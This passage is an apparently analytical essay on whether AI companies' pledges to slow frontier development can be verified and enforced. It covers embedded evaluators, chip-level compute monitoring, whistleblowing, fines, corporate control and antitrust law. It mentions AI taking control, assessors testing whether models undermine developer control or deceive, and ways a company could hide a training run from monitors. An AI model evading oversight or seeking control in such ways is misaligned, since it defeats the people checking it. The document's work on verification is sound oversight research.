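Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be better evidence than the delay. Nolan reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from teams that build and run its models, and was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company would struggle to fake the move because so many employees know which team they work on, but it could still send them back later.

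### How much time would a 14-day wait buy?

In the same essay, Amodei made a promise about recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step. He recommended that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first for models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and let a qualified agency lengthen it.

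In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström calculated the total delay from the shorter wait. Suppose Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI from taking control. If each wait delays the process by the full 14 days, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same method, the legal waits that Amodei recommends would add up to 360 to 540 days. Häggström would like companies to stop altogether, whatever their rivals do, and thinks even six generations may be too optimistic.

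His calculation assumes that no progress happens during each wait, but Anthropic's researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, they would do as much as in about 9.3 days with the new one, so each wait would set them back only about 4.7 days. Six waits would then delay them by 28 days, not 84. The delay would be even shorter if Anthropic already spends part of those two weeks testing a new model before researchers start using it.

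A wait can be useful even if it gains little time overall. A model that helps design its successor might pass on a flaw, and testers could use the two weeks to find it first. But Amodei's wording doesn't require Anthropic to extend the wait if the tests go badly. Anthropic also has to judge which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at improving capabilities. The second judgement may be hard because the same engineering often helps with both safety and capability.

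| Act of restraint | What the company gave up | When the public learned of it | Whether outsiders can check it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Several weeks of training | Afterwards | Not without inside access | It ended after several weeks |
| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Shortly before the planned date | They can see releases, but not internal use | A later model came out in November |
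| Moonshot removing cyberattack material | Some hacking ability | At the model's release | Partly, by testing the published weights | It applies to one model |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Some earlier launch dates | After the pause began | Yes, for public releases | When Anthropic has improved its classifiers |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | During or just before the delay | Not without inside access | January at the earliest |
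| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Early use of each new model in capability research | In advance, for future models | Not without inside access | No date |

Amodei also made a larger promise, almost in passing. He wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Under this pledge, Anthropic would stop even if its rivals didn't, but the pledge depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. Outsiders can't observe those beliefs, and to act on the pledge, the leaders would have to admit that their whole strategy had been a mistake. Holding Anthropic to this promise would be about as hard as holding OpenAI to its 2018 promise to assist a rival.

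### Who should set the pace, and who gains?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The dare has some force because outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive who says the race is too fast but stays in it is trapped or prefers to race. Companies can reply that they are in a real prisoner's dilemma and may not be legally free to agree on limits among themselves. But no company needs an agreement to delay its own training. Anthropic delayed its training that autumn, though only by as much as it expected its competitive position to withstand.

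Dave Karpf objected to the companies setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February, which makes that prediction hard to dismiss.

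This is a charge of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the law would burden its rivals more. If each company had to spend $50 million a year on tests, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to give up. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that people had accused the company of this before.

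Some of his proposals do not fit the charge well. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm just because they had complied with AI regulations. A company that wanted only to protect itself would usually ask for one national law and protection from lawsuits. A 60-to-90-day wait would also first delay whichever company trained the most capable model, which Karpf himself thought was likely to be Anthropic.

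A self-interested rule may also be a good one, just as the Asilomar safeguards weren't worthless because scientists wanted to avoid legislation. But outsiders can learn little from Anthropic's support for a law about what the company would do without it. Anthropic has so far volunteered a 14-day delay, and would have to accept at least 60 days if Congress required the longer wait.

Amodei defends small voluntary steps with a theory he calls the race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose Anthropic for that reason. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes its rivals race faster, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that leading makes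 other companies move faster and that a company in second place would still have some influence by example. But he thinks the example works better when the company is in the lead.

The autumn's events give the theory some support. Seventeen days after Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, six companies signed an accord that called for independent outside assessment. But assessment burdens a company less than delay does, so a stronger test would be whether OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period at least as long as Anthropic's before any law requires one.

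## Can outsiders check that a company is holding back?

If OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period, its rivals would want to know whether the company was keeping to it. How soon they could find out would depend on what the company had promised not to do.

### What a breach leaves behind

A pledge not to release a model is the easiest to check, because a breach gives customers access to the model within hours. A checker mainly needs an agreed definition of release that covers "experimental" versions and early access for selected partners. A company could still release a new model under an old name, and testers might need days or weeks to notice the change in performance.

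A large training run is harder to see. It keeps a data centre full of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Outsiders can find the building in satellite pictures, estimate its electricity use and trace some of the chip purchases. From this they can estimate what the company could train, but they can't tell what it is training, because the same chips also run models for customers. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that when tens of thousands of chips start or stop together, a data centre's power demand can rise or fall by tens of megawatts. A grid operator might therefore notice a large training run, but wouldn't know whether it had passed an agreed limit, and the company could smooth out the changes in demand with batteries.

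Company B's hypothetical pledge sets a limit of 10²⁷ operations. If 100,000 chips each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Outsiders who learned of the breach only when the model went on sale would learn of it after nearly four months of training, plus the time the company spent on testing. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that this is realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training and the public found out only because the companies said so. If outsiders can't detect a pause in training, they probably can't detect the start of a training run either.

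A company's internal use of a new model for AI research leaves almost no evidence outside the company. An outsider would need records of which employees and automated agents ran the model, what they asked it to do, and whether the results went into the next model. Without those records, the only sign is that the company's later models improve faster, which could have many other causes.

| Pledge | What a checker needs | What outsiders can see | Likely detection lag without inside access |
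|---|---|---|---|
| No release | A definition of release, and a list of partners with early access | The model itself | Hours or days, longer for private access |
| No large training run | Records of what the chips did, and training logs | Buildings, electricity use, some chip purchases | Several months, often until release |
| No internal use for AI research | Usage records, code, conversations with staff | Faster progress later on | A year or more, possibly never |

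These lags are rough estimates, but they differ enough to matter. By the earlier detection-lag formula, a three-month lag requires a monthly discount factor of 0.79, and a twelve-month lag requires 0.94. A breach of Anthropic's 14-day wait would be over long before outsiders could detect it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to supply the missing records. In September 2026 Amodei called them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Until recently, outside testers usually got a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour,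 adds that pre-release testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is even stronger for restraint pledges, because even thorough tests of a finished model don't show when the company trained it or what the company has already used it for.

METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR also commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions, at the company's request, and found them justified on balance. But METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

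Under these older terms the company could still suppress a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the August report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their text. Anthropic did neither, but when a company has a veto, readers who see no critical review can't tell whether the evaluators found no problems or the company blocked their findings.

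On 15 October 2026 Anthropic changed the terms. A METR team now has access like that of employees and will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

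### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November shows what this kind of access can produce. METR worked on it from 12 August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

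The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is based mainly on an index that combines many test scores. METR found that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration.

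Even with months of inside access, METR couldn't measure the effect of internal AI use precisely. The index also mostly reflects tasks with clear right answers. The measurement's plausible values run from barely faster to almost three times as fast, so a pledge to keep AI research below a certain speed would be very hard to enforce with it. A ban on using a particular model for a particular purpose would be easier to check, because a usage record could show whether the company had broken it.

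The access did expose a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the acceleration below a factor of two. The version METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

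Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its central estimate. But its safety policy set the threshold at a factor of two, so readers needed to know how close to that the company thought it was. The case is encouraging because an outsider found the discrepancy and published it without needing Anthropic's approval. The speed is less encouraging, since METR's review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out 113 days later.

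Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so the public also has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival deciding whether to hold back would therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

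In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' current safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Readers could then form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Competitors could also learn from each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially awkward to share in private.

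Cotra's objection has less force against a precise restraint pledge. If a company has promised not to start a training run above 10²⁷ operations, an evaluator can report whether it kept that promise without revealing anything about how the company trains its models. METR examined the kind of data an evaluator would need, on training computation and AI use. But it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so if a team with similar access reported no violation, that couldn't rule out a run the company had hidden.

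### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

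| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no results published on internal-only models |
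| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes.)

None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI is holding back. They assess how models behave and how well OpenAI's safeguards work, which is valuable, but OpenAI could pass every assessment while training as fast as its chips allow. The restriction on Transluce makes a pledge about internal use especially hard for outsiders to check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Their full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which does little to help a rival check the pledge.

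Transluce discloses the other terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

Apollo's terms are somewhat better for readers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

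In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible assessors, but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, and it means that OpenAI narrowed a promise about access within about two months, even though giving access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing.

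### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't turn its examiners away. American law gives them the right to inspect the bank's affairs, and their agencies can impose fines, order the bank to stop a practice and remove its executives. METR has no such powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has too many social ties to Anthropic's employees to count as independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people.

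Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the point about authority still holds. A company that meant to break a pledge could end the arrangement first. Its rivals would notice the evaluators leaving and could take that as a warning, so the arrangement would still be useful. They couldn't be sure, though, because a company might also end it over a dispute about security or money. In his second essay, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would take that choice away from the companies.

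Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, METR can publish what it finds. This is one advantage it has over them, because if a pledge depends on rivals responding to a breach, those rivals have to hear about it. Regulators may also fail to use their legal powers. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, found that the Fed's supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

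### Counting chips and computation

Evaluators can miss a training run that nobody tells them about. Monitoring the chips themselves could make such a run harder to hide. The best-known design is Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. Shavit meant it for governments, but companies could adopt much of it by agreement. It has three parts:

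1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove which declared run produced those weights.
3. Someone tracks the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

An inspector could find a forbidden run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses a tenth of them for the run. The chance that *n* random picks all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, so 44 picks give a 99 per cent chance of finding it. If the run uses only one chip in a hundred, the inspector needs 459. A run on fewer chips is harder to find, but it also takes longer, which gives the inspector more chances.

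Cruder records of how a company uses its chips could also help. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month. If trustworthy records show that 90 per cent of those operations went to serving customers, the remainder would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, and the inspector could rule out a breach without looking inside any model. But it is hard to prove what the 90 per cent did, because chips used for reinforcement learning spend much of their time generating answers, just as they do for customers. A company could therefore pass off some training as ordinary service.

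Much of this technology doesn't exist yet in a form that rivals could trust. Shavit left several technical problems open, including how to stop a developer from forging the record of a training run. Two years later, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), described six largely independent ways for states to check one another: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They thought these could eventually work together, but some of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined cheats. In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for such tools. Monitoring may become more expensive as companies accumulate chips, as it does in Gan's model of a pause between states.

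Even perfect chip records would become less informative as training methods improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company could match today's 10²⁷-operation model with a quarter of the computation after 16 months. If AI's help with research cut the halving time to four months, it would need a sixteenth. The company could therefore build steadily more capable models while staying within its limit. A long-lasting pledge would need a limit that falls over time, and someone would have to decide how fast it should fall.

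Chip records are also poor evidence about how a company uses its models internally, because running a finished model to design experiments looks much like running it for a customer. The company would have to let an inspector see who was using the model and why, so checking would still require people inside the company.

### Employees who speak up

Even without an inspection system, insiders revealed that OpenAI had given its Superalignment team less computing power than it promised. A forbidden training run would involve many engineers, and any one of them could report it.

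Suppose 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent a month, and the breach is more likely than not to be reported within three weeks. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's monthly chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 22 per cent a month and the median delay grows to nearly three months. Fear also spreads among colleagues, so their decisions wouldn't be independent and the delay could be longer.

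Whistleblower law protects only some of the reports that could expose a broken restraint pledge. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. An engineer who only keeps a training run going might not qualify. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people with the relevant authority inside the company, but not to journalists. A broken pledge also isn't in itself a catastrophic danger.

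OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made its employees more cautious. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

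Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, even those who mean well. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who discovered a broken pledge would now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, according to one of them, involved contact with an outside evaluator.

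The agreements that OpenAI signed five weeks later don't offer that person an easy alternative. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but an employee who wanted to report a breach in confidence would still have to let the company know first.

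## What makes a broken pledge costly?

An employee or evaluator who exposes a broken pledge doesn't by doing so make the breach costly. Somebody also has to punish the company, and the punishment has to outweigh what the company gained. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the pledge, *p* the chance that outsiders discover the breach, *s* the chance that somebody then succeeds in penalising it, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will keep the pledge when

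*p* × *s* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a secret training run would let a company release a new model early and earn an extra $1 billion. If outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of finding out, and a regulator who knows about the run has a 40 per cent chance of winning a case, the penalty must exceed $1 billion / (0.5 × 0.4) = $5 billion to deter the run. Penalties from different sources add up, so a fine, a shareholder lawsuit and the loss of some customers might together deter a breach that none of them would deter alone.

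### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.law) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework, and allows only the state's attorney general to sue for it.

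Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures, or about $127,000 a minute. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or about eight minutes of revenue. The penalty clause doesn't define a violation, but even if a court counted each day of a 100-day training run as a separate violation, the maximum would be $100 million, or about 13 hours of revenue. In the example above, a single $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, compared with a gain of $1 billion.

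| Law | What it requires | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Following one's own safety framework, reporting serious incidents, making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
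| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing the systemic risks of the most capable models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, since August 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Not deceiving consumers | Usually nothing for a first offence, then over $50,000 for each violation of an order | FTC |

Only the EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. It is 3 per cent of annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation, but with the same chances of detection and conviction it still wouldn't deter a breach worth $1 billion.

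Companies can show that they meet the EU's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own test of what is acceptable, as under the Seoul undertaking, but here the Commission can demand evidence and restrict or recall a model. The Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. But California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to the National Law Review.

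Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined an AI company under these rules by early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Even when a law requires a company to keep a promise, vague wording evidently leaves room to argue over whether the company broke it.

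A company can also weaken the promises in its SB 53 framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in the policy isn't automatically enforceable under the law. Nor is the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in an essay, though he wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise such steps over time. Adding the wait to the SB 53 framework would be an easy way to do so, and would at least give the attorney general something to enforce.

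Rules against deception cover a company's promises wherever it makes them. The FTC has used these rules against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook paid no fine when it settled such a case in 2011, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order that came with the settlement. A restraint pledge would be a harder case because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot based on when its maker trains new models.

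Deception law also punishes lying rather than racing. A company that sincerely promises to pause, then changes its mind and announces the change, probably hasn't deceived anyone. These rules are therefore most useful against secret breaches, and do little about the time inconsistency that can lead a company to abandon a sincere pledge.

### What investors can punish

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave another group, investors, grounds to sue. American securities law lets investors recover losses if a company knowingly misled them about something important and the share price fell when the truth came out. For false statements in the S-1 filing, investors don't have to prove that the company knew they were false.

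The sums can be far larger than those under SB 53. If a company worth $1 trillion falsely announced that it had stopped training, its share price might rise by 5 per cent. Investors who bought a tenth of its shares at the inflated price, and still held them when the truth came out, would lose about $5 billion if the price fell back. Regulators can act too. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle charges that, after two crashes, they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

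Securities law holds a company to a statement about the present more strictly than to a promise about the future. "We have stopped training" is true or false on the day the company publishes it, whereas "We will stop if the risks become too great" is a forecast. The law shields most forecasts that come with proper warnings, although not those a company makes in an initial public offering. Anthropic's S-1 contains many warnings, including one that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

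A securities suit also requires that investors lost money. If Anthropic secretly trained a model during its pause and the share price rose when people found out, shareholders would have little to sue over. The people most harmed by a breach may be rivals who held back or members of the public, and securities law doesn't compensate them.

Shareholders may push a company to break its pledge. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement in its S-1 as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who bought shares on that basis would have reason to object to a long pause. By October, Anthropic had also made roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, almost 12 years' revenue at the third-quarter rate. That comparison overstates the burden because revenue is growing, but a company with such large bills can't stop improving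 its products for long without worrying its creditors.

Anthropic has some legal protection if it holds back. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders who sued over a pause would probably lose if the directors had made an informed and disinterested decision. But directors who decide to race have the same protection, and members of the public can't sue to enforce the public purpose.

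### Who controls Anthropic

A chief executive's promise is worth more if nobody can easily overrule or replace the person who made it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two arrangements that keep control away from ordinary shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

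Together these arrangements protect a pause from impatient investors. Even a fund that bought every share on the market couldn't elect a new board, which removes one of the dangers described earlier, that new owners would abandon a promise they hadn't made.

The arrangements offer much less protection if the founders change their minds. The trust could in principle remove directors who broke a pledge, but its power to elect directors doesn't oblige it to, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that shortly before the listing, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant, so the trust lacked a majority of sitting directors. Its three directors could at best tie with the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister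 Daniela, and Dario would break the tie.

Both arrangements can also change. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a safeguard under which a supermajority of stockholders could act against the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust since the listing.

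Anthropic's employees get a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, and many of them joined because of the company's stance on safety. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust to escape a pledge, they might have to persuade these employees, the people most likely to disapprove. But the employees also hold ordinary shares, which a long pause could make less valuable.

### When keeping a pledge is the offence

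Companies that hold back together may also break the law by keeping their promise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

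A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement. The risk grows as the commitment becomes firmer. Felstead considers an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests everyone's models and triggers the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Notifying rivals, verifying compliance and punishing defectors would make a joint pledge credible, but Felstead's most troubling point is that all three also help to prove that an agreement exists.

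Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the people at risk are mostly not their customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

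Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,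 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Endorsing an essay commits a company to very little, so it is weak evidence of a conspiracy, just as it is weak evidence of restraint. But if they succeeded, the damages could be large. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $5 a month less to 10 million people for six months, they would lose $300 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $900 million. Under SB 53, a company that broke its own framework once would owe at most $1 million.

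Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July to reduce this risk. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, under several conditions:

- The companies' exclusive purpose must be to reduce listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Self-improving AI counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others.
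- They must first give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.
- If someone sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.
- The attorney general can still ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the listed risks overall.

The bill would make a joint pledge legal but not binding. It would set no penalty for a company that notified the Justice Department of a pause and then broke it. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders couldn't use them to check what the companies had promised.

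Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker than a new law but wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The article isn't neutral, since its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One of them noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

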